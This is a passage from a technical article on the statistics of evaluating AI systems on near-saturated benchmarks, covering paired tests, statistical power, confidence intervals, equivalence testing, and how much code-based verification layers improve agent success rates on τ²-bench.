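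The mid-p column comes from a less strict version of the test, which subtracts half the probability of the observed split from the one-sided p-value before doubling it. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact test was too strict, with a false-positive rate that never exceeded 3.7% when 5% was allowed. The mid-p test stayed under 5% in every scenario and found more real differences, so they recommend it. With the mid-p test, five one-way fixes are enough for significance, but four still aren't.

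Four fixes out of four is significant under the older test based on the normal distribution (p = 0.046). Fagerland and colleagues found that this test's false positive rate exceeded the 5% limit in 29% of scenarios, though never by more than 0.4 percentage points. Because a perfect result can be significant under one version of a test but not another, researchers need to choose the version before they see the data.

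### Power and the minimum detectable difference

Power is the probability that a study will give a significant result if a difference of a given size exists. Suppose the check halves the underlying failure rate, from 4 in 164 to 2 in 164, and never breaks a correct solution. Across many studies, each with 164 new tasks of the same kind, it would fix two tasks per study on average, but the exact test requires at least six fixes for significance. That would happen in about 1.6% of the studies. A perfect check would reach significance in only 21% of them, those in which the baseline failed at least six tasks. A null result was therefore likely even if the check was perfect.

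The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a study would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. A check that breaks nothing must fix an average of about 7.9 of the 164 tasks, or 4.8 percentage points, for 80% of studies to show six or more fixes. The baseline's score leaves room for an improvement of at most 2.4 points, half the smallest improvement that this benchmark could reliably detect.

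With more discordant pairs, researchers can use an approximation, which *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies to systems that answer questions about videos:

minimum detectable difference ≈ 2.80 × √(d/n)

Here n is the number of tasks and d is the share that are discordant. The 2.80 is 1.96, for the 5% significance level, plus 0.84, for 80% power. Because the limit depends on d, it can differ between two comparisons on the same benchmark. In the video study, one kind of change altered the outcome of only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions, so a 3.0-point gain from it was better evidence than a 3.5-point gain from another kind of change that altered more outcomes.

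The approximation fails near the ceiling. In the invented data, results differ on 4 of 164 tasks, so d is 2.4% and the formula gives 3.4 points. But the pass rates cannot differ by more than d, which is 2.4 points.

A true difference only 70% as large as the minimum detectable difference would still come out significant about half the time, so the minimum is not a strict cut-off. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of bias in models that grade other models' answers, shows how to use the figure. It reports a minimum detectable improvement of 4 to 5 points with 400 items, and says its null results should be read as "no evidence of effect at n=400" rather than as "no effect".

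### Halving a failure rate from 30% and from 2%

A user may care about halving failures whether the starting rate is 30% or 2%. To a researcher the two cases are very different. If each condition gets its own set of tasks, the number needed per condition for 80% power is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates and 7.85 is 2.80 squared. The last column of the table below gives the number needed if both conditions attempt the same tasks and the better one never fails a task that the other passes.

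| Failure rate | Difference | Different tasks, number per condition | Same tasks, nothing broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 15% | 15 points | 118 | about 52 |
| 2% to 1% | 1 point | about 2,300 | about 790 |

The second difference is 15 times smaller, and the formula squares the difference, so the sample would have to be 225 times larger if nothing else changed. But scores near 100% vary less by chance, so the net increase is about twentyfold.

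Using the same tasks in both conditions removes the chance that one condition draws easier tasks than the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" gain in precision and recommends paired comparisons wherever possible. How much pairing reduces the number of tasks needed depends on how often the check breaks a task. If it fixes 1.5% of tasks and breaks 0.5%, the net gain is still 1 point, but the study needs about 1,560 tasks instead of 790. If failures in the two conditions are unrelated, the number goes back up to about 2,300.

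In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) made 40 comparisons among five small open models on four benchmarks, and the unpaired method needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Even so, in 11 of the 40 comparisons the benchmark was too small to detect the observed gap with 80% power, including all seven comparisons with a gap of 2 points or less. Kotawala also warns about the common shortcut of taking the sample size from a calculator for unpaired data and scaling it down for the correlation between the systems. With three of the five formulas and tools tested, this shortcut gives half the number of questions the study needs.

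All these numbers hold only if the tasks are independent. If many tasks come from the same software project or school subject, a benchmark provides less evidence than the same number of independent tasks would. MMLU-Pro, for example, has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The fourth- and fifth-ranked models in Kotawala's data are 6.6 points apart, and 432 independent questions would be enough to detect that gap. But the gap comes mainly from a few subjects, and allowing for this raises the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark has. The second figure is rough because there are so few subjects, but the requirement clearly rises.

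### Intervals near 100%

A p-value doesn't tell a reader which differences remain plausible, so researchers also report intervals. For AI evaluations, much of this practice goes back to Miller, who noted that developers usually put the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead was more than noise. He proposed treating the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger imagined set, and reporting each score with a standard error. The usual 95% interval for a pass rate p̂ on n tasks is then

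p̂ ± 1.96 × √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n]

This formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept that it works for benchmarks with thousands of tasks but show that it fails for small ones. Two of the failures occur near 100%. When a system passes every task, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and so is the width of the interval, as if there were no uncertainty left. When it fails only a few, the interval can extend beyond 100%. Both happen with 164 tasks:

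| Method | 162 of 164 passed | 164 of 164 passed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97.1% to 100.5% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 95.7% to 99.7% | 97.7% to 100% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 95.7% to 99.9% | 97.8% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 95.7% to 99.6% | 97.8% to 100% |

The Wilson method finds every true pass rate that is compatible with the observed score. It tests each rate using the chance variation that rate would produce, so the variation doesn't vanish when the observed score is 100%. Statisticians call the result a score interval. The exact method does the same with binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation, and its intervals tend to be a little too wide. The Bayesian method treats all pass rates as equally likely at first, updates on the results, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the probability.

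The three alternative intervals nearly agree. For 162 passes, each has a lower end more than a percentage point below that of the normal interval. The Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from 0.3% to 4.3%, so its upper end is more than ten times its lower end.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known true pass rates to see how often each method's interval contained the true rate. With 100 tasks, the normal 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time, averaged over true pass rates from 0 to 100%. It does worse when the true rate is near 100%. For example, a system with a true rate of 98% will pass all 100 tasks in 13% of runs, and the interval in those runs is the single point 100%, which excludes the true rate. At that true rate, the interval therefore contains the true rate at most 87% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian method for single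 scores.

Their title warns about benchmarks with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but near the ceiling the number of failures matters more than the number of tasks. Their formula gives a normal interval that extends above 100% whenever a system fails one, two or three tasks on a benchmark with at least 14 tasks. This happens even when a system fails three tasks out of 10,000, though the interval then exceeds 100% by much less.

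The same correction applies to the difference between two conditions. In the invented example the normal interval for the gain runs from −1.2 to +3.6 points. The paired version of the score interval runs from −1.7 to +4.7. The data are compatible with a check that does more harm than good and also with one that removes every failure. (Whether an interval is narrow enough to call two systems equivalent depends on a margin that researchers must set in advance.)

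### How much each task reveals about ability

A saturated benchmark can measure a pass rate precisely and still say little about ability. Item response theory, the statistical theory behind many school and admissions tests, explains why. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, gives each system an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. The probability of a pass is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

Suppose a new model has half the old model's odds of failing any task. On tasks that the old model passes 50% of the time, this improvement in ability raises the score by 17 points, to 67%. On tasks that the old model passes 98% of the time, the same improvement raises the score by 1 point, to 99%.

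Scores near 98% also fluctuate less, so the smaller movement is somewhat easier to see than it would be at 50%. Item information combines both effects. It is the square of the slope (how fast P rises with ability) divided by the chance variance of a single result. In the Rasch model the slope is P(1 − P), and so is the variance, which leaves

information = P(1 − P)

If p is the pass rate, p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.0196 at 98%, about 13 times less. A benchmark of 164 tasks that a model passes 98% of the time is therefore about as informative as 13 tasks that it passes half the time.

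That comparison assumes that all the tasks are equally difficult, which is the best case for a test with a 98% average. If the model instead always passes 96% of the tasks and passes each of the other 4% half the time, the average is still 98%, but the information per task falls to 0.01, and all of it comes from that 4%.

### What reruns, new tasks and new scaffolds add

A model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so part of any measured difference is luck. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a comparison on five tasks in which one configuration led another by 0.054, with a single task contributing an advantage of 0.300. After three runs of each configuration, the lead shrank to 0.0035 and the advantage on that task fell to zero. Jarmak also cites a study of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which scores from single runs varied by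 2.2 to 6.0 points.

Averaging several runs reduces this kind of luck, but not the luck of which tasks ended up in the benchmark. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (He uses a variance of 1/9 at one step where his assumptions give 1/12, so the figures should be 12.9 and 6.8.) With the corrected variance, even endless repetition would leave the minimum at 5.7 points, and only more questions could reduce it further.

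How much reruns help near the ceiling depends on whether the model fails the same tasks each time. Suppose a researcher runs the 164 tasks ten times each. If the baseline fails the same four tasks every time, the 1,640 attempts still contain only four tasks that a check could fix. If the failures are occasional slips that could happen on any task, there will be about 40 of them, and a check that halved that number would probably show a significant effect. In both cases the researcher should average the ten results for each task before calculating a standard error, because treating the attempts as 1,640 separate tasks would overstate the evidence. The researcher also should not make the model's output less random just to get steadier scores, since this can change the performance the benchmark is meant to measure.

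More tasks have limits of their own if the claim is about models in general. In October 2026, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nine agent benchmarks with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. (They counted each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model.) They asked how reliably each benchmark ranks the models, and measured this with a coefficient between 0 and 1:

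reliability = M/[M + T/n_t + S/n_s + E/(n_t × n_s)]

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. T measures how much the models' relative standing changes from task to task, S measures how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold, and E is the remaining noise. n_t is the number of tasks, and n_s is the number of scaffolds.

Adding tasks shrinks the contributions of T and E but not that of S. With invented values of M = 1, T = 1, S = 0.5 and E = 3.3, a test with 50 tasks and two scaffolds has a reliability of 0.77. Infinitely many tasks would raise it to 0.80. Keeping the 50 tasks and using four scaffolds would raise it to 0.86.

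In the real data, Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. By contrast, spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raises the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

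The limit on what tasks can add does not apply to comparisons of fixed combinations of model and scaffold, for which reliability was already between 0.94 and 0.99. Even so, the benchmarks might not be able to separate two nearly equal systems, because reliability depends on how much the competitors differ, and these leaderboards include both weak and strong systems. If every system on a leaderboard passed about 98% of the tasks, reliability could be much lower.

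For the invented check, what to add to the experiment depends on the claim. A company that will use this model with this scaffold needs more tasks, preferably ones the model often fails. A researcher who wants to claim that such checks help strong models in general also needs other models and scaffolds.

### Power computed from the observed difference

After a null result, researchers sometimes calculate the power their study would have had if the true difference were the one they observed. They then report that power was low and suggest that a larger study would have found an effect. Berg, Christensen and Ried‐Larsen criticise this habit in physiology in *The corruption of power* (2023), and statisticians have objected to it for decades.

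Calculating observed power adds no information because it only converts the p-value into another number. As *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* explains, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of 50%. Larger p-values correspond to lower power, so every non-significant result will seem to come from a weak study, however large the study was. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* lists the practice as a common reporting error for this reason. In the invented example, the normal version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.32, which corresponds to an observed power of 17%.

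Kotawala's diagnostic divides the number of tasks in a benchmark by the number needed to detect the observed gap. It has the same limitation for a single comparison, as he acknowledges, but it can still help in planning a follow-up. The invented study would need about 1,280 tasks to detect a true gain of 1.2 points if the rate of disagreement stayed the same. But the observed gain is very uncertain, so a researcher who plans around it may use far too many tasks or far too few.

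A power calculation does give readers new information when the difference it assumes is chosen independently of the results. Jarmak advises choosing that difference before the study, as the smallest change that would alter a decision. If the check must halve the failure rate to justify paying for it, the relevant power is the 1.6% calculated above, whether the check fixed three tasks or none.

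## When "no difference" may be claimed

A study that fails to find a difference has not shown that there is none. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) warns medical researchers against confusing the two. It describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins that had 100 patients, although its own sample-size calculation had called for 1,800. The trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result if a worthwhile difference existed. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

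The same mistake can hide a treatment that works. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a statistically significant effect, but the combined results showed that the drugs cut mortality by 22%.

Data can show that a difference is smaller than a stated amount, but never that it is exactly zero. The stated amount is called the equivalence margin if researchers choose it before they see the results, as the largest difference too small to matter.

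### Two one-sided tests

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no difference. An equivalence test checks whether they contradict the assumption that the difference is at least as large as the margin. A small study therefore makes a null result more likely in an ordinary test but makes equivalence harder to claim.

The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains for psychologists. For the 164-task comparison of a model with and without a check, it works like this:

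1. Choose a margin, such as 5 points.
2. Assume that the check raises the pass rate by 5 points, and calculate how often a gain as small as the observed one, or smaller, would occur.
3. Assume that the check lowers the pass rate by 5 points, and calculate how often a result as good as the observed one, or better, would occur.
4. Claim equivalence only if both probabilities are below 5%.

The observed gain was 1.2 points. Results differed between the two conditions on only four tasks, too few for the normal approximation, so the p-values below come from the paired score method.

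| Possibility to reject | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| The check raises the pass rate by at least the margin | p = 0.019 | p = 0.28 |
| The check lowers the pass rate by at least the margin | p = 0.001 | p = 0.019 |

The data support equivalence with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 2, because the check might still raise the pass rate by 2 points or more. The 90% interval gives the same answers, since it runs from −1.1 to +4.0 points and so fits inside ±5 but not ±2. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error rate.) A researcher who chose the margin after seeing this interval could pick 4.1 points and claim equivalence.

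Non-inferiority requires only one of the two tests. Someone who wants to add the check for other reasons may only need to know that it does little harm. The lower row tests this, and the check passes at both margins. The upper row is the relevant one for someone who wants to remove the check to save money, and the data do not support removal if a loss of 2 points would matter.

In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, Moutesidis (2026) applied a non-inferiority test to a real verification layer. An AI agent searched deliberately vulnerable web applications for security flaws, and a second model reviewed each finding before it went into the report. Such a reviewer may throw out true findings along with false ones, so Moutesidis required in advance that the full system keep at least 90% of the true findings, and that the data show this with 95% confidence.

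The system kept 76 of 81 true findings, or 93.8%, but the lower confidence bound was 87.5%, so it missed the 90% criterion. It could have lost at most three findings and still passed. The result also doesn't show that the true rate is below 90%. The uncertainty is probably larger than the bound suggests, because the 81 findings came from only ten runs and the calculation treats them as independent. A model also decided which findings were true, and a human check of its decisions was still pending.

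An earlier experiment in the same paper found no significant difference in recall, the share of known flaws that the agent reported (p = 0.158). Moutesidis did not call this equivalence, because he had not set a margin. For the later experiment he set a margin of one flaw in either direction, and the median recall was identical in all conditions. On one of the two applications, though, the median run found only 3 of 19 known flaws, so the margin was a third of the number found.

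### Equivalence that comes from the ceiling

If two systems each pass at least 95% of a benchmark, their scores cannot differ by more than 5 points, so showing that they are equivalent within 5 points tells readers almost nothing beyond the scores themselves. An equivalence test can still fail on a small benchmark, because the whole confidence interval for the difference has to fit inside the 5-point margin, but with enough tasks it will almost always pass.

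Suppose a model fails 10 of 400 tasks, and a check fixes all ten without breaking anything, raising the pass rate from 97.5% to 100%. The test against a gain of 5 points or more gives p = 0.011, and the result easily passes the test against a loss. By this standard, running the check counts as equivalent to not running it, even though it fixed every failure.

Two systems with equivalent scores on a saturated benchmark may still differ greatly in ability. Suppose one passes 95% of the tasks and the other passes 99%. A large enough benchmark would show that they are equivalent within 5 points. Under the Rasch model, however, the second system has about five times the first one's odds of passing any given task. On tasks that the first passes half the time, the second would pass 84%, a gap of 34 points.

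### Choosing a margin by its consequences

A useful margin depends on what an error costs. Suppose the online shop pays 10 cents per refund request for the check, and an error costs it 40 dollars on average. The check pays for itself if it prevents more than one error in 400 requests, a gain of 0.25 percentage points. The shop can therefore defend a margin of at most 0.25 points when it claims that it can do without the check. With a margin of 5 points, it might give up a check that saves twenty times what it costs.

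Statistics alone can't set the margin. *baymedr*, a paper on software for Bayesian tests of medical treatments, leaves the choice to experts in the field or to regulators. The margin can also come from the accuracy of the measurement. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) describes an invented study of deer that ignores differences in heart rate below 10 beats per minute, because estimates of energy use based on heart rate are no more accurate than that.

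When researchers have no theoretical or practical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect their study has enough power to detect. This is risky on a saturated benchmark. In the 164-task example, the margin would be about 4.8 points, twice the headroom, so even a perfect check would count as making no meaningful difference.

A margin set in advance can still be too wide. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) compared how well models solve the same kinds of puzzle in English and Korean. They had set a margin of 10 points, and the differences ranged from −2.7 to +5.0, so they reported equivalence. But on the English versions, the best and third-best models were 7.6 points apart, which is also inside the margin. A 10-point difference is therefore not negligible to a reader choosing which of those models to buy.

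In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) asked 47 people to compare ten models' answers to 62 questions with experts' reference answers. Eight models deviated from the references by 78% to 81%, and the other two by 47% and 49%. The paper calls the eight "ceiling" models, but high deviation is a poor result, so they had plenty of room to improve. All 28 pairs among the eight were equivalent within 5 points, and 24 within 3.

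The ratings can register a difference, as the two better models show, so these results are more informative than a tie on a saturated benchmark. The reason for the 5-point margin is weaker. Aledhari and colleagues chose it because the gap between the two groups of models was much larger, at 30 to 48 points across subject areas, though their own results give 19 points for one of the six areas. A larger gap elsewhere doesn't show that 5 points is too little for a user to care about.

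They also describe the eight models as statistically indistinguishable, which their data contradict. When the models are compared question by question, Llama deviates 2.9 points less than Qwen, with a standard error of about 0.5. That is a reliable difference, and it also lies within the 5-point margin. As Lakens explains, a difference can be both significant and too small to matter. (The paper names an unpaired test, which would give p ≈ 0.06 for this pair, so the count of 28 seems to come from a paired test.)

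### Percentage points and ratios of failures

A rise from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures, while a rise from 60% to 61% removes one failure in 40. A margin on the ratio of failure rates distinguishes these two gains, which a margin in points treats as equal because both are 1 point.

*Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, a paper on machine learning in healthcare, requires the ratio of two risks to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. This margin allows failure rates from 1.6% to 2.5% if the baseline fails 2% of its tasks, and from 24% to 37.5% if it fails 30%. In the 164-task example, the check cut failures from four to two, a ratio of 0.5 with a 90% interval from roughly 0.16 to 1.6. Those results show equivalence within 5 points, but they are compatible with a check that removes more than 80% of failures and with one that adds 60%.

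A small difference in points matters most when a job has many steps. If every step must succeed and the steps fail independently, the chance of finishing the job is the success rate per step multiplied by itself once for each step. For 50 steps, that gives

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36 and 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

| Steps in the job | 98% success per step | 99% success per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% |
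| 50 | 36% | 61% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% |

A 1-point difference in success rate per step grows to about 24 points over 50 steps. Real agents may succeed more often than this calculation implies, because they can sometimes notice and repair a failed step. If failures are concentrated in a few difficult jobs, more of the other jobs will succeed.

Running the calculation backwards gives a margin. Suppose a user of the better system would accept a fall of at most 5 points in the share of 50-step jobs completed, from 61% to 56%. The success rate per step can then fall only from 99% to about 98.83%, so the margin per step is 0.17 points.

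Ratios are very unstable when there are only a few failures, and they are undefined when the baseline has none. Reporting the number of failures in each condition lets readers work out both measures.

### How many tasks a claim of equivalence needs

Developers often compress a model to run on cheaper hardware, then say it performs as well as the original. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. None stated a numerical margin in advance or published the task-by-task results that a reader would need to check the claim.

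Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median difference in score was 2.2 points, but the two models' results differed on a median of 12% of tasks. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical scores, the two models passed different tasks.

The number of tasks needed for an equivalence test depends on this disagreement. Singh's planning formula is

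n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d/m²

where d is the share of discordant tasks and m is the margin as a fraction. It assumes that the true difference is zero. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the typical disagreement is 14%, and the formula gives 2,164 tasks for a margin of 2 points. On GPQA, a set of harder science questions, the disagreement is 4.8% and the formula gives 749.

Singh intends these sample sizes to give 80% power, but they give only about 60%. The value 0.842 allows a 20% chance of failure in a single one-sided test. When the true difference is zero, each of the two tests fails 20% of the time, on opposite sides, so at least one fails 40% of the time. To limit the total to 20%, each test may fail only 10% of the time, and this requires 1.282 instead of 0.842. Lakens gives the formula in this form, as do Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the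 Two One-Sided Tests*:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d/m² ≈ 8.56 × d/m²

All of Singh's sample sizes should therefore be about 39% larger. MMLU needs about 3,000 tasks and GPQA about 1,040. Certifying equivalence also takes more tasks than detecting a difference at the same margin, the reverse of what Singh says. The multiplier for detection is 7.85, which is higher than Singh's 6.18 for equivalence but lower than the correct 8.56. The audit's main result does not change, because with either equivalence multiplier, only one of the 11 claims with enough information for the calculation rested on too few tasks for a 2-point margin.

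For the 164-task example, where 2.4% of tasks are discordant, a margin of 2 points would require about 520 tasks. The shop's margin is 0.25 points. The shop needs only one of the two tests to justify removing the check, so the multiplier is 6.18, but it would still need about 24,000 requests if 2.4% of them were discordant.

Singh argues that the required number of tasks depends on how often the systems disagree, not on how difficult the benchmark is. Near the ceiling the two are linked, because two systems that each fail 2% of tasks can disagree on at most 4%. Showing equivalence within 2 points then takes at most about 860 tasks, compared with 3,000 on MMLU. Equivalence in points therefore takes fewer tasks to establish on a saturated benchmark, although the result is less informative about ability.

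### Bayesian alternatives

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Unlike an ordinary p-value, it can provide evidence for no difference. Halsey cites a convention by which a factor of 3 is moderate evidence and 10 is strong evidence. In the 164-task example, the check fixed three of the four discordant tasks and broke the other. If the check makes no difference, the probability of a three-to-one split in its favour is 0.25. Under the alternative hypothesis that every possible share of fixes is equally likely beforehand, the probability is 0.20. The Bayes factor is 0.25/0.20 = 1.25 in favour of no difference, which is close to no evidence.

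The factor depends on what the alternative hypothesis predicts. If a researcher assumes beforehand that the check fixes at least as many tasks as it breaks, the factor becomes 0.77, which slightly favours the check. Researchers therefore need to state and justify their prior assumptions, as they would a margin.

Bayesian estimation can also give the probability that the true difference falls within the margin. With a uniform prior over the probabilities of the four possible outcomes for a task, the true difference has about a 72% chance of being smaller than 2 points in either direction and about a 99% chance of being smaller than 5. Many people find these probabilities easier to interpret than a pair of p-values, but near the ceiling, a high probability of a difference below 5 points has the same weakness as a successful equivalence test.

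Bayesian methods are most useful for separating informative null results from uninformative ones. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* applied a standard Bayes factor to 43 null results from a leading medical journal. The evidence for no effect was strong on average but varied greatly between studies, and larger samples generally gave stronger evidence.

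## Why a saturated test says little about a verification layer

A verification layer raises a pass rate by turning failures into passes, and lowers it by rejecting correct work. The change in the score therefore depends on both how good the layer is and how often the model fails without it. When the model rarely fails, even an excellent layer changes the score very little.

### What a layer repairs and what it ruins

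Four quantities determine the net gain in task success:

- f is the baseline failure rate, the share of runs that fail without the layer.
- d is the share of those failures that the layer catches.
- r is the share of the caught failures that the model then repairs.
- w is the share of good runs that the layer ruins through false blocks, which are rejections of something correct.

Without the layer, a share f of all runs would fail. The layer catches f·d of them, and the model repairs f·d·r. The other 1 − f would have passed, and false blocks ruin (1 − f)·w of them. This gives

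net gain = f·d·r − (1 − f)·w

Suppose the online shop's layer catches 80% of wrong refund decisions, the model corrects 60% of those caught, and false blocks ruin one good decision in 200. For a model that fails 70% of the time, the net gain is 0.70 × 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.30 × 0.005 = 0.3345, or about 33 percentage points. For a model that fails 2% of the time, it is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0047, or about half a percentage point.

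| Baseline failure rate | Repaired (points) | Ruined (points) | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 33.60 | 0.15 | +33.45 |
| 30% | 14.40 | 0.35 | +14.05 |
| 10% | 4.80 | 0.45 | +4.35 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.49 | +0.47 |
| 1% | 0.48 | 0.50 | −0.02 |

In every row, the layer is the same and the model repairs 48% of its failures. As the model improves, it has fewer failures to repair, while false blocks can ruin more good runs. At a failure rate of 2%, false blocks cancel half the benefit of repairs. The gains and losses are equal when f/(1 − f) = w/(d·r), which here is at a failure rate of about 1%, and below that rate the layer lowers the pass rate.

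On a benchmark of 164 tasks with a 2% failure rate, this layer would repair about 1.6 tasks and ruin about 0.8, far too few for a significant result.

The firing rate is the share of runs in which the layer rejects or returns something. The shop's layer correctly rejects something in 56% of runs with the 70% model, but in only 1.6% with the 2% model. False alarms make up a larger share of rejections when failures are rare, as in screening healthy people for a rare disease. If every false block ruins its run, false alarms account for 0.3% of the runs with a rejection for the 70% model and 23% for the 2% model. The real shares would be higher, because a model can often recover from a false block by trying again.

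These calculations assume that d, r and w stay the same as the model improves. Real layers show when that assumption fails.

### Checks that stop forbidden bookings

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied a verification layer made of ordinary program code. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, in which an agent handles customers' requests and must follow a written company policy. The booking tools do not enforce that policy, so if the agent cancels a reservation that the policy protects, the cancellation goes through without an error. With GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, 78% of the failures they observed left the database in a wrong state without any error message.

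The verification layer runs before each change to the database. It reads the relevant records, then allows or rejects the change. If it rejects the change, it gives a reason, and the agent can try something else. The main version has four checks, which test whether a reservation may be cancelled, whether a baggage change follows the rules, whether the agent is trying to alter the number of passengers, and whether the agent has read a record before changing it.

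Reddy and colleagues ran each of the 50 tasks five times with the checks and five times without. The checks raised the number of successful runs from 74 to 105 out of 250. That is an increase from 29.6% to 42.0%, or 12.4 points, with a 95% interval of 4.0 to 21.2. They then repeated the experiment with 15 new runs per task, and success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The replication makes it unlikely that the gain came from lucky runs, but it used the same 50 tasks, so it can't show how well the checks would work on new ones.

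The gain amounts to 31 of the 176 original failures, or 18%. A layer that repaired the same share on a test with a 2% failure rate would gain less than 0.4 percentage points, even if it caused no new failures.

### Firing rate times effect

A check can change a run only if it fires. Reddy and colleagues therefore approximate the total gain as

total gain ≈ share of cases where a check fires × gain in those cases

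To apply this, they divided the tasks according to whether any check had fired. They did the same for GPT-5.2, a much stronger model.

| Model and tasks | Number of tasks | Success without checks | Success with checks | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, a check fired | 26 | 13.8% | 33.1% | +19.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no check fired | 24 | 46.7% | 51.7% | +5.0 |
| GPT-5.2, a check fired | 18 | 33.3% | 66.7% | +33.3 |
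| GPT-5.2, no check fired | 32 | 76.9% | 74.4% | −2.5 |

For GPT-4o-mini, checks fired on 52% of the tasks. Scores on those tasks rose by 19.2 points, which accounts for 10.0 points of the overall 12.4-point increase (0.52 × 19.2). The other 2.4 points come from tasks on which no check fired. They may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the change on those tasks runs from −5.0 to +14.2.

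The way the tasks were divided may also have contributed. A task was put in the "no check fired" group if the model happened to attempt nothing forbidden in its five checked runs. The model may still have attempted something forbidden in the unchecked runs, which would make the checked runs look better even though the checks did nothing. Researchers can avoid this by also running the checks on the baseline runs and recording, but not blocking, the actions they would have rejected.

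The firing rate depends on the tasks as much as on the layer. In the same experiment, the gain was 30.0 points on eight tasks chosen because they invite the forbidden actions. Reddy and colleagues rightly treat the result for all 50 tasks as representative.

The evidence on GPT-5.2 is weaker. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the interval for that gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and there was no replication. Still, its results show that a lower firing rate can coincide with a larger benefit per firing. Checks fired in 43 of its 250 runs, compared with 83 for GPT-4o-mini, but on the tasks where they fired, GPT-5.2 gained about 0.7 successes per run with a rejection and GPT-4o-mini about 0.3. A likely reason is that the stronger model is better at finding a permitted alternative (a higher r). On one task, GPT-4o-mini kept running into the same rejection and failed all five times.

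### One precise check and one that was nearly always wrong

Reddy and colleagues also compared each rejection with the task's reference solution. They counted a rejection as correct if the reference solution avoids the rejected change, and as a false block if it makes it. This audit included a fifth check, on the cheapest fares, that the main version leaves out. The last column shows how the success rate changed when they removed one of the five checks.

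| Check | Rejections | False blocks | Precision | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 0 | 100% | −2 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 20 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage rules | 42 | 40 | 5% | +3 |
| Cheapest fares | 18 | 3 | 83% | +6 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 0 | 100% | +4 |

The baggage check was wrong in 40 of 42 cases. With a weak model, the good checks can repair so many failures that they hide this defect. A strong model would make most of those repairs unnecessary, but the false blocks would remain.

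The removal figures give only limited support to Reddy and colleagues' conclusion that the cancellation check accounts for almost the whole gain. Removing that check lowered the score by 2 points, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of 12. Removing the passenger check, which made no false blocks, apparently raised the score. The paper gives no intervals for these changes, and several of them may be noise.

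### A null result with plenty of headroom

Reddy and colleagues ran two further experiments as negative controls, expecting no benefit. In the retail part of τ²-bench, the tools enforce many of the rules themselves, so the agent sees an error when it tries a forbidden action. Successes fell from 40 to 37 of 64 runs, and the interval for the change includes zero. The researchers attribute most of the drop to a bug that made their layer block corrected attempts.

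The other control was BFCL, a test of whether models call software functions correctly. The layer checked that each requested function existed. The score was 52.5% without the layer and 51.0% with it, but the layer rejected none of the 200 items, so the 1.5-point difference can only be variation between runs.

BFCL left almost half the items for a layer to improve on, but the result was still null. A gain requires headroom, but the model also has to make the kind of mistake that the layer looks for.

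### Do gains shrink as models improve?

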